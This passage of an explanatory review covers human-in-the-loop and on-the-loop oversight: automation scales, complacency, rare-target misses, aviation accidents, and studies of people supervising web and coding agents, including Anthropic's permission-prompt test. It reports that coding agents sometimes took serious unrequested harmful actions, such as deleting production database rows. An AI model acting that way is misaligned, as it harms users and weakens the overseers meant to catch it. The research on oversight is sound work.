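# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight, and what the operator understands

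## What is the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop?

Human in the loop and human on the loop are the two standard ways to keep a person in charge of an automated system. When a human is in the loop, the system cannot act on a decision until a person approves it. When a human is on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Pilots, drone crews, doctors and bank staff work under one or the other, as do users of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. The person who approves or supervises is called the operator.

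The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. It also calls for automated systems to keep users informed of the system's operating mode, intent, function and output. Users need this information because an operator can have full authority to refuse a decision without knowing enough to tell whether it is a good one.

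### What happens if the operator does nothing

The difference is clearest when the operator is away. With a human in the loop, decisions accumulate and the system takes no action until the operator returns, whereas a system with a human on the loop keeps operating as before.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines both terms. A person is in the loop of a decision process if no causal chain in that process can produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its decision by default, but some possible intervention by that person would prevent, modify or override it. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. An operator who throws the switch becomes a cause of that outcome, so the two roles can look much the same at the moment of intervention. They differ when the operator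 does nothing, because only the process with a person on the loop still produces a decision.

An absent operator in the loop therefore causes a delay, which somebody will usually notice, while an absent operator on the loop has no visible effect until a bad decision has gone through. This comparison covers the operator who fails to press the button but not one who presses it without reading.

The labels also apply to individual decisions rather than whole machines. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct it live, but a person who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand still has some control over it. Baum and Laux count setting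 limits in advance as on-the-loop control, along with watching live and reviewing logs afterwards. Only the person watching live can change the decision at hand, while someone reviewing logs can correct only later ones.

### From ten levels to three loops

In the 1970s, engineers distinguished between systems that wait for a person and systems that act by default. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people work with remotely controlled undersea vehicles and manipulator arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and no autonomous robot could handle one-off jobs on the seabed, so the practical course was to add a modest computer to a remote-controlled arm and leave the planning to a person.

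An example program for one such arm, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn, pulled, and measured the force. Strong resistance meant the nut was still on the thread, so the arm moved back, let go and turned again. The operator was in effect on the loop, though not called that, and could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

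Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation runs from a person working alone to a computer that ignores the person:

| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | No action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of alternatives | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | No action |
| 4 | Recommends one alternative | No action |
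| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Action when the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Action |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Action |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to do so | Action |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Action |

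The change from in the loop to on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6. At levels 7 to 9, the computer has already acted, so the operator is on the loop only if there is still something to halt or reverse. These three levels differ in whether the operator finds out about the action. The scale therefore measures both the operator's power over an action and the operator's knowledge of it, which do not necessarily rise and fall together.

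Airline pilots work with automation in two ways that fall in the middle of the scale. Under management by consent, the automation acts only after the pilot explicitly agrees. Under management by exception, it starts actions on its own and continues unless the pilot objects. The Airbus A320 was an early example of management by consent, since it would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. Otherwise, flight management computers of that generation worked largely by exception and could fly a whole route as programmed unless someone changed the instructions.

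In the survey *Automation management strategies*, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred management by consent, in which the automation needs the pilot's approval before it acts. The reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted toward management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. Consent therefore appeals less to pilots when they are busy and have little attention to spare. Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point.

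Consent also proved a weaker safeguard than pilots' preference for it would suggest. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while answering instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry it out in the wrong way. Although the pilots were in the loop throughout, they often missed these conflicts and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure.

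The best-known definitions of the two terms come from discussions of weapons. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) described future drones that could decide for themselves whether to attack. Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009) reported that, under the plan, people would monitor more and decide less but keep the authority and the ability to override the system.

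Three years later, Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into three types in its report *Losing Humanity*. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both by itself, supervised by an operator who can intervene and end the engagement. An out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input or interaction. A US defence directive of the same year used the term "autonomous weapon system", which, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted, covers weapons with and without human supervision.

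Human Rights Watch uses the term "fully autonomous weapons" for out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons whose human supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop. On this view, a weapon may count as fully autonomous even if a person can stop it, depending on what that person can see and do in the time available.

### Why one label is too coarse

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split Sheridan's earlier single scale into four, one for each function that automation can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can be set at its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. They added that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so when automation takes over three of the functions, the person's work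 on the fourth changes too.

The label "in the loop" describes only the last step of a decision, the release of the action. Suppose one loan officer reads the application, phones the employer, forms a view and presses a key to release the money. Another presses the same key after software has collected and weighed the documents and recommended a decision. Both officers are in the loop, since no loan goes out without them. But an officer's understanding of a loan depends mostly on gathering and analysing the information, which software did for the second officer.

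Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe the same difference using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a machine can compute. They model the system and its operator as an oracle machine, a program that can pause, write a question on a special tape, and receive an answer from an outside source, in this case the operator. A question is a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. The answer "stop" does not count as leading to a different output, because a halted machine has no output.

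If the machine never sends the operator a real query, Chiodo and colleagues call the arrangement trivial monitoring. The output depends only on the input, and the operator can only stop the computation early. If the machine sends exactly one real query and the operator's answer is the output, they call the arrangement endpoint action, which mathematicians know as a many-one reduction. If it sends more than one real query, perhaps with no limit fixed in advance, the arrangement is involved interaction, which corresponds to a Turing reduction.

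Their example is a route planner. A planner that produces one route, which the driver can only accept or reject, allows only trivial monitoring. One that lists the fastest, the most reliable and the most fuel-efficient route leaves the endpoint action to the driver. In involved interaction, the user starts with a goal such as "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner asks about dates, luggage and passengers. It may end up advising the user to take the train.

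Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each real query gives the operator another chance to apply a value or catch a problem. They accept that more queries also create more branches in the computation, which makes its behaviour less predictable. Their formal argument establishes how many chances the operator gets, but experiments are needed to find out whether people use them.

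The two classifications disagree about a very common case, in which an operator must approve every decision but can answer only yes or no. Baum and Laux place this operator in the loop because nothing happens without the yes. Chiodo and colleagues call the same operator a trivial monitor, which they equate with a human on the loop who can only stop the process. Neither side is wrong, because Baum and Laux consider whether the action occurs, while Chiodo and colleagues consider whether the operator influences its content. If a refusal sends the case back and a different decision comes out, the operator is no longer a trivial monitor, even though the buttons on the screen look the same.

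The two terms fit AI agents even less well. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that placing agents on a "single autonomy ladder" hides the variables that most strongly determine usefulness and risk. They separate how much authority an agent has to change things, how long its goals and credentials persist, and how directly its actions affect the outside world. An agent in a resettable simulator and an agent with access to a live bank account might both have a human on the loop, and the label would hide nearly everything an overseer should care about. Zhu and Cai also call it an error to treat "an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

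### Understanding a decision and understanding the system

Human-factors researchers call the operator's grasp of what is going on "situation awareness". The standard definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot who reads 900 feet on the altimeter has perceived the altitude. Comprehension is realising that 900 feet is too low for this point in the approach, and projection is predicting that the aircraft will come down short of the runway. An operator can have the first level without the others, for example by reading all the numbers on a screen correctly but drawing no conclusion from them.

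Researchers became interested in intermediate levels of automation partly because they hoped to protect this awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explains that designers had usually given each task wholly to the person or wholly to the machine. Researchers proposed intermediate levels to keep operators involved and to reduce the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been supervising automation are less able to notice its failure and take over.

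Situation awareness concerns events as they unfold. Oversight also calls for knowledge, built up more slowly, of what the system does well and where it tends to go wrong. An operator can have either kind of knowledge without the other. For example, an operator may understand one recommended payment perfectly without knowing that the software pays twice whenever a supplier sends the same invoice under two numbers. Knowing the system helps an operator choose which decisions to check, and checking decisions is one of the main ways operators learn about the system.

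### Summary approval

Some systems wait for a person's approval but do not present each decision separately. In summary approval, the person approves many recommendations or steps at once, based on a condensed account of them. An AI agent might summarize a forty-step plan in a paragraph and ask once for permission. Accounting software might show a manager a single page of totals and ask them to release the day's payments.

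An operator who must approve a summary of the system's recommendations is in the loop, because nothing goes ahead if the operator does nothing. But the operator's view is closer to a supervisor's, and can be poorer, since a supervisor may at least see the separate decisions. Writing the summary is also a form of information analysis, and the system usually does it, so the operator judges the system's recommendations with the help of the system's own account of them. If the operator can only answer yes or no, Chiodo and colleagues would class the arrangement as trivial monitoring, however formal the approval.

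Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, written with advanced AI in mind, describes a way to save an operator's time without condensing decisions into summaries. Before each action, there is a very small probability that the system consults a person. Otherwise, it does what it predicts the person would have told it to do. The operator rules on few decisions but can examine each in full, which may not be possible when approving summaries of every decision.

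For example, a company's software might recommend 1,000 supplier payments a day. On average, ten of them (1%) are wrong because the amount is off, the bank account belongs to someone else, or the company has already paid the invoice. One operator has eight hours a day to handle all the payments.

With a human in the loop, the operator approves each payment with the invoice on the screen. An operator who handles 1,000 payments in eight hours, without a break, has just under 29 seconds for each. If the operator does nothing, no supplier gets paid.

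(b) The operator watches the payments go out and can stop them. A moving list shows each payment's supplier, amount and account number, at the same average pace of one every 29 seconds. If the operator does nothing, all 1,000 payments go out, including the ten bad ones.

(c) The operator approves 20 batches of 50 from summaries. Each summary gives the number of suppliers, the total sum and a statement that the invoices match the orders. The operator now has 24 minutes for each batch, and no money moves if the operator does nothing. A batch contains 0.5 bad payments on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that a batch contains at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, so roughly eight of the twenty batches contain a bad payment on a typical day.

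The operator can block each of the ten bad payments under all three arrangements, but sees different information in each. Suppose a £400 invoice has a wrong account number. Under (a), the number is on the screen next to the invoice, and the operator has half a minute to compare them. Under (b), the number goes past in a list. Under (c), it does not appear, and the batch total is the same as if the number were right.

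## What happens to understanding when a person supervises instead of deciding?

Under two of the three arrangements in the payments example, the wrong account number appears on the operator's screen, but the operator may not notice it. Because of the out-of-the-loop problem, people who supervise automation often spot its failures late and then need more time to work out what has happened.

Despite its name, the out-of-the-loop problem also affects people who are formally in the loop. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count three jobs as out-of-the-loop work, none of which involves controlling the process directly. A supervisor watches what a computer does, agrees or disagrees with it, and can take over or direct it to a new goal. A monitor scans displays for a critical event, such as a temperature needle moving past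 a limit. A passive information processor tries to follow another controller's actions well enough to accept or reject them, and anyone who approves a system's recommendations is doing this job.

### Why supervisors lose track

In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley gives three reasons why people who supervise automation lose situation awareness: they process information passively, they get different feedback, and their attention drifts.

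Passive processing is the least obvious of these. To do a task, a person has to form a view of the situation, think of options and choose one. A supervisor receives an option the system has chosen, like the loan officer whose software had already weighed the documents. An officer who weighs the documents personally will also remember some of that work when the same applicant returns.

Supervisors get less feedback because automation that corrects small disturbances also hides them. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, so the pilots did not know about the power loss until the autopilot could no longer correct for it. The jet then stalled and fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. A pilot flying by hand would have had to push harder and harder on the controls to keep the aircraft straight, and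 would probably have wondered why.

People shift their attention to whatever seems to need it. In 1987 an MD-80 airliner crashed on take-off at Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set, and only one person on board survived. The crew had not checked the settings by hand because they relied on an automated warning, which failed.

Kaber and Endsley add that manual skill decays over months or years of disuse. The other three effects can begin within a single session.

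### Seeing the data without grasping it

Operators may understand little of a situation because they were inattentive and missed the data, or because they saw it all but processed it passively. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris used a navigation task to distinguish these causes. People chose routes with the help of an expert system (a program that gives advice from stored rules), at several levels of control between manual navigation and full automation. Then the expert system failed, and they had to decide for themselves.

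People who had relied on the automation were slower to decide after it failed, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. They still knew what was on the display but understood less well what it meant for their route. Their comprehension, the second of the three levels of situation awareness, had declined, while their perception had not. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, since perception should also have declined if people had simply stopped looking. How much awareness people lost also depended on how much control they kept.

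This is the most important result in the early research for anyone designing oversight, because the people in the experiment were doing fine by the obvious test of attention, which is to ask operators what the screen shows.

Slow reactions are weaker evidence of lost understanding than direct measures of awareness. Drivers in automated cars have responded to critical events much later than drivers in manual control, and only after an alarm sounded. They may have lost track of the traffic, or they may have known that an alarm would sound and waited for it, which is a different problem and perhaps easier to fix. Endsley and Kiris could draw a stronger conclusion because they measured awareness as well as reaction time.

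### Steady automation and wandering attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) identified other conditions in which attention does fail. In the study, 40 people each completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

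The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at either a low or a high level for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the variable one. Parasuraman and colleagues described this as the first empirical evidence of how automation complacency affects performance.

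Complacency usually means checking a system too little because it is usually right. The experiment suggests that consistency also leads people to check less, since the constant routines included poor ones. People have a reason to keep watching a routine that keeps changing, but they stop noticing one that always behaves the same way, even if it behaves badly.

The effect also disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed. The participants could monitor well, but when they had three jobs, they gave less attention to the one a machine was already doing, which is reasonable until the machine fails. Testing operators on monitoring alone can therefore be misleading. If the person watching the payments go out catches every planted error during an afternoon with nothing else to do, the company has learned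 little about how that person will perform while also answering calls from suppliers.

According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. The review also covers automation bias, which is following a system's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they do the wrong thing because the system advised it. Teams make these errors too, and neither training nor instructions prevent them, so telling operators to be more careful is a poor safeguard. The review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both.

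### Does more automation always cost more understanding?

Intermediate levels of automation were meant to keep most of the benefit of automation without the operator losing awareness. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports that the few studies that had tested this systematically gave mixed results.

Kaber and Endsley ran an experiment to find the best level of automation. They divided a task into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and gave each function to the person, the computer or both. This produced ten levels, from manual control to full automation. Thirty university students played a simple game at these levels. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen, and the students had to eliminate them before they got there. There were always too many to eliminate them all, so the students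 needed a strategy.

Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation cut out three times at random and left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the game three times and asked questions to test the student's perception, comprehension and projection.

Students performed best when they did the planning and the computer helped carry out the plan. They dealt with far more boxes this way than under manual control, but with fewer when the computer helped generate the strategy. More automation therefore did not reliably improve performance, even in normal operation. Deciding with a computer takes effort because the person has to consider the computer's ideas as well as their own.

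For the same ten levels, Endsley reports that people were slowest to recover from a failure when the automation had let them queue tasks in advance, even though they had chosen every task themselves. Choosing tasks in advance does not keep a person informed of their progress, so when the automation stopped, these people probably had to find out how far the computer had got before doing anything else.

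A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey found that more automation helped routine performance but harmed performance when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning later looked for this trade-off in realistic work settings and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues replied that this work had not properly tested the effect.

The dispute is hard to settle because workplaces differ from laboratories in ways that could make failures either easier or harder to handle. Professionals have years of knowledge, colleagues and written procedures, any of which might soften the effects of a failure, while a student in an experiment has known the task for about an hour. But failures at work are also rarer and stranger than those in experiments, which may occur three times in ten minutes. The laboratory evidence is good enough to make the trade-off a sensible default assumption, but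 not to predict how large the loss will be in a particular control room or bank.

An operator's understanding depends on the kind of help AI gives as well as the amount. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) concluded that AI which helps people understand events, particularly by combining large and varied data sets, is the most useful and the least likely to put them out of the loop. AI that improves decisions may be useful if people can easily see the basis for its advice. The report also found that real-time transparency compensates significantly for out-of-the-loop deficits. Operators miss much of this benefit if they get the system's reasons only after it has acted.

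### A wrong turn near Cali

In 1995 a Boeing 757 from Miami hit a mountain on its approach to Cali, Colombia. Endsley uses the accident to show how pilots lose awareness in a cockpit with a flight management computer.

The highly experienced crew had left Miami an hour and a half late. The first officer was flying, while the captain talked to air traffic control and operated the computer. The controllers had no radar. The pilots took a clearance to Cali as permission to fly there directly. Entering a direct route into the computer removed Tulua, an intermediate point, from the programmed route. The controllers then offered a different runway and approach, and the crew accepted.

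The captain asked to fly via the Rozo navigation beacon, marked R on the chart. The crew entered R in the computer, but its database used R for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft banked left, away from Cali.

More than a minute passed before the pilots noticed that they were off course. They spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened, then turned back towards Cali. The aircraft was descending the whole time. The pilots knew their altitude, but there is no indication that they knew how close the ground was before the ground proximity warning sounded.

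The crew had commanded the turn, so they were formally in full control of it, but they didn't understand what was happening. The same was true in the navigation experiment, though here the consequences were far worse. Endsley counts the minutes they spent puzzling over the computer as an out-of-the-loop problem, and also mentions fixation, the urge to keep working at the automation until it does what it should. Endsley recommends training pilots to recognise when to give up on the computer and fly by hand.

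Still, we can't tell from the accident how much supervision itself was to blame. The pilots were in a hurry, and the chart and the database used different names. The display also made some mistakes easy, because it drew the programmed route as a clear line but didn't show the terrain below. Endsley calls the result a "false world", in which the line looks equally convincing whether or not the route is right. Pilots could check the route against a paper map, but that took time, and under pressure people tend to ignore the source that is harder to use.

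### Watching an AI agent use the web

With AI agents, ordinary computer users become supervisors, usually without training. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such users protect an agent from dark patterns, which are web designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. A typical example is a box already ticked to share the user's data.

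Tang and colleagues built 16 mock shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on the other eight. They watched recordings of the agent, with its plan in text in one panel and its actions in the other. Participants approved by letting the recording run and objected by skipping the task. Nobody told them the study was about dark patterns.

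Supervisors did better than people working alone on ten of the 16 patterns, the same on four and worse on two. Tang and colleagues report 14 improvements, which matches their figures only if the four ties count as improvements. In each tie, everyone avoided the trap, whether supervising or working alone.

The agent deserves some of the credit. In an earlier phase without a supervisor, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 traps by itself, and on those 11 the supervised avoidance rate was above 90%. On the remaining five, Operator had stopped to ask the user. These are the cases in which a person's judgement mattered most:

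| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings that harm the user | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |

Supervision helped with four of the five traps, and helped a great deal with two. At least half of the supervisors still fell for each of the other three. Each rate comes from only about 11 people, so the exact figures are imprecise, but having an agent stop and ask clearly does not solve the problem if the person cannot see what is wrong.

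People avoided more dark patterns when supervising an agent than when working alone, but they noticed fewer of them. Participants reported no awareness of a dark pattern in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. That difference is only about a dozen answers, which is weak evidence on its own, but the interviews give it some support. Several people had looked only at the product the agent picked and missed the manipulation around the others. One participant said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

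Participants did better while noticing less mostly by stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This is a decent rule, and it requires no understanding of the web page. Stopping the agent also had no downside in the experiment, because it only meant skipping a recording. Someone who needs the train ticket that the agent is buying will be slower to stop it.

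Following the display also took attention. Eight participants described switching between the two panels and often missing actions as the screen changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the panels showed its actions but not its reasons. Interpreting the agent left participants less attention for examining the website. When the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, they almost always looked before agreeing, though none received enough requests for approval fatigue (the decline in scrutiny over repeated requests) to become a serious problem.

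### Working software that its developer cannot explain

The supervisors in the web experiment watched tasks that weren't their own. Programmers who use AI agents have more at stake, since they may have to repair the result later. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) compared what ten experienced developers asked of a coding agent, what they did while it worked, and what they could explain afterwards.

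The developers used GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to add features to a golf tournament application with about 67,000 lines of code that none of them had seen before. They had up to two hours and 15 minutes for six tasks, with 136 automated tests to pass. After each task, they explained their approach and how their solution worked. Three AI models graded the explanations against the code each person had submitted, with a maximum of 14 points across the first two tasks.

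Eight of the ten developers were either above the median on both performance and understanding or not above it on either. The other two were above the median on only one. One passed 112 tests but scored zero for understanding, explaining, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." The other passed only 31 tests but scored 10 out of 14 for understanding.

The first of these developers had full authority over the work but no grasp of it. No one could tell this from the test results. The developer stopped the agent nine times, started nine new chats, and used nearly 30% of their prompts to ask the agent to verify its work. Intervening often is therefore poor evidence that an operator understands what is going on. A person may interrupt because they have spotted a mistake in the agent's reasoning, or because they want an error message to go away.

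Across the whole group, developers with low understanding asked the agent to check its work in 21.9% of their prompts, compared with 15.2% for those with high understanding. The two kinds of developer with high understanding also ran more command-line tests themselves. Only a person who runs the test has to decide what to test, although asking the agent for a check can look similar from outside because it also produces a test result.

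Developers with high understanding spent a larger share of the session, by 16 percentage points, watching the agent read and edit files and run commands. They hardly ever opened the code itself. The group that read the most code had low understanding and did poorly on the tests, though its high reading figure was mostly due to one member.

This seems to contradict the experiments in which watching a machine left people with a weaker grasp of the task. The difference may come from what the developers did between spells of watching. They wrote the instructions, tried out the application and sent the agent back with corrections, so they had expectations to compare with what they saw. The people who watched recordings of Operator could only let it continue or give up. If that explanation is right, supervisors keep their understanding to the extent that they still have to think about the task,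 and the hours they spend watching are a poor measure of how well they understand it.

Ten people are too few to settle the matter, and Qiao and colleagues present their patterns as descriptions of this sample, without claiming causes. Watching may have helped developers understand more, or they may have watched because they could follow what was happening. Screen recordings also show which window is open, but not whether anyone is looking at it.

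## Does approving every decision keep the operator informed?

Supervisors lose track of automation partly because nothing requires them to look at it. Requiring approval before each action ensures that somebody responds to every decision, but that person may approve it without looking. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve medical AI outputs before using them.

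If the operator in the payments example works a more realistic seven hours, instead of eight without a break, they have about 25 seconds for each of the 1,000 payments. In that time they have to compare the supplier, amount and account number with the invoice, consider whether the company has already paid it, and press a key. A five-minute phone call about one doubtful invoice uses up the time for about twelve other payments.

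*Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Duke Health's summary of a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, lists four conditions for effective human judgement: time to assess a system's outputs, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. The payments operator can challenge and stop any payment but is short of time. More time would help only if the operator spent it checking payments, but people who answer one request after another tend to check less.

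### Why an approver misses the bad payment

Automation bias can begin with the first request of the day. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it may work. People may use a system's advice as a substitute for gathering information. If they see the system's answer first, they may also anchor on it and look for evidence that confirms it. A request for approval is usually a recommendation too, because the software puts forward only payments that have passed its own checks. An operator who sees "matches order" beside the £400 invoice has a reason not to compare the account numbers.

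Approval fatigue grows with the number of requests. In *A Human in the Loop Is Not in Charge*, Safahi (2026) recalls years of watching review queues in the payments industry. Reviewers read the first case of the morning with care, glanced at the fortieth, and by the hundredth were clicking by reflex. Safahi describes them as conscientious people who had learned that the system was almost always right or harmlessly wrong. Everyone could see the downside of slowing down, while a miss usually went unseen. This is one practitioner's recollection, without figures, but the experiments below found a similar decline.

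People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets that people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. If one payment in a hundred is bad, an operator reviewing payments faces the same 1% rate.

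Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancers stayed about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases together, which made cancers common. According to the news article *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work but only 12% of the same cancers in the later review. The images were the same, so the difference came from how people searched them.

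Eye-tracking research gives part of the explanation. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that no target is present, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also raise fewer false alarms, so the habit is efficient as long as misses do little harm. One of the researchers writes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have little voluntary control over the habit, and that reminding themselves the target is important does not stop it.

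An operator's chance of catching an error depends on how rare that kind of error is, as well as how rare errors are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a mobile game about airport screening spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Suppose ten of 1,000 daily payments are bad, nine with a wrong amount and one with a stranger's account number. The account-number error occurs in only 0.1% of payments, so an operator who is good at spotting wrong amounts may still miss it.

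Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people often see rare targets but answer too fast. They found far fewer misses when people could correct their last answer. An operator whose keystroke releases the money has no such chance. Hasty answers explain some of the misses, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later researchers have found the tendency to miss rare targets hard to eliminate. It also mentions drivers who overlook road hazards when hazards become rare.

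These causes overlap in practice, but each should produce a different pattern. Automation bias should appear from the start of a shift, while approval fatigue should get worse as requests add up. The rare-target effect should weaken when errors become common, however many requests there are.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic ran the largest direct test of approval prompts. Its coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, asking for permission as it goes. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced these prompts with an automated check by default for most individual and team customers. The check allows or blocks each action, and after repeated blocks the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.

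A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that a person had approved. It allowed the other 116, and people blocked six of those, or about 5%. Adding a human reviewer after the automated check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

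Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could the rare-target effect, since a tester who has approved 50 harmless commands has learned to expect harmless ones. Each tester saw only one planted dangerous command, so the rates compare different people, and those still working after 50 prompts may have differed from the rest.

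Fatigue cannot explain most of the failure, because testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session, before they had answered many prompts. A shorter session would therefore have prevented only a small part of the failure.

The testers worked in a codebase built for the study, where a mistake could not hurt them or anyone else. Developers protecting their own files might check commands more carefully, although the testers also had a reason to be careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it gives no figure from this experiment for how many harmless commands the automated check would have blocked. That figure matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The experiment also measured blocking rather than comprehension. Some testers may have blocked the command without understanding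 it, and others may have read it and approved it because they assumed that a test environment was safe.

Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click OK every few steps does not make them safe, but points out that the automated check still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. The experiment shows that people did badly at this task, even if the automated check is worse than Anthropic believes.

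Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a high approval rate alone doesn't show that they are inattentive. In the payments example, 99% of payments are good, so an operator who never made a mistake would approve 99% of them. A careless operator can be told from a careful one only by how they handle a bad request, whether planted or real. Users' settings are more informative. Anthropic found that 62% had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, so many had given up part of their review.

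Anthropic examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. The figure was 2.4% among those with the automated check. Because these percentages cover only flagged sessions, they do not measure the risk in ordinary ones. Users also chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work. The comparison agrees with the experiment but would not be enough to support the conclusion on its own.

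### Physicians and a failing AI

Perhaps the testers did badly because they had little stake in the task and didn't need to form their own view. Schlicker and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with people trained to make the required judgement, and had half of them reach a verdict before seeing the AI's.

The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Schlicker and colleagues call them all physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. An AI system also gave an answer for each recording. The researchers told participants that it was 96% accurate in validation, but had set its answers by hand so that its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. For the last ten, the screen also showed the sound wave of a different recording, which gave participants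 another sign that something was wrong.

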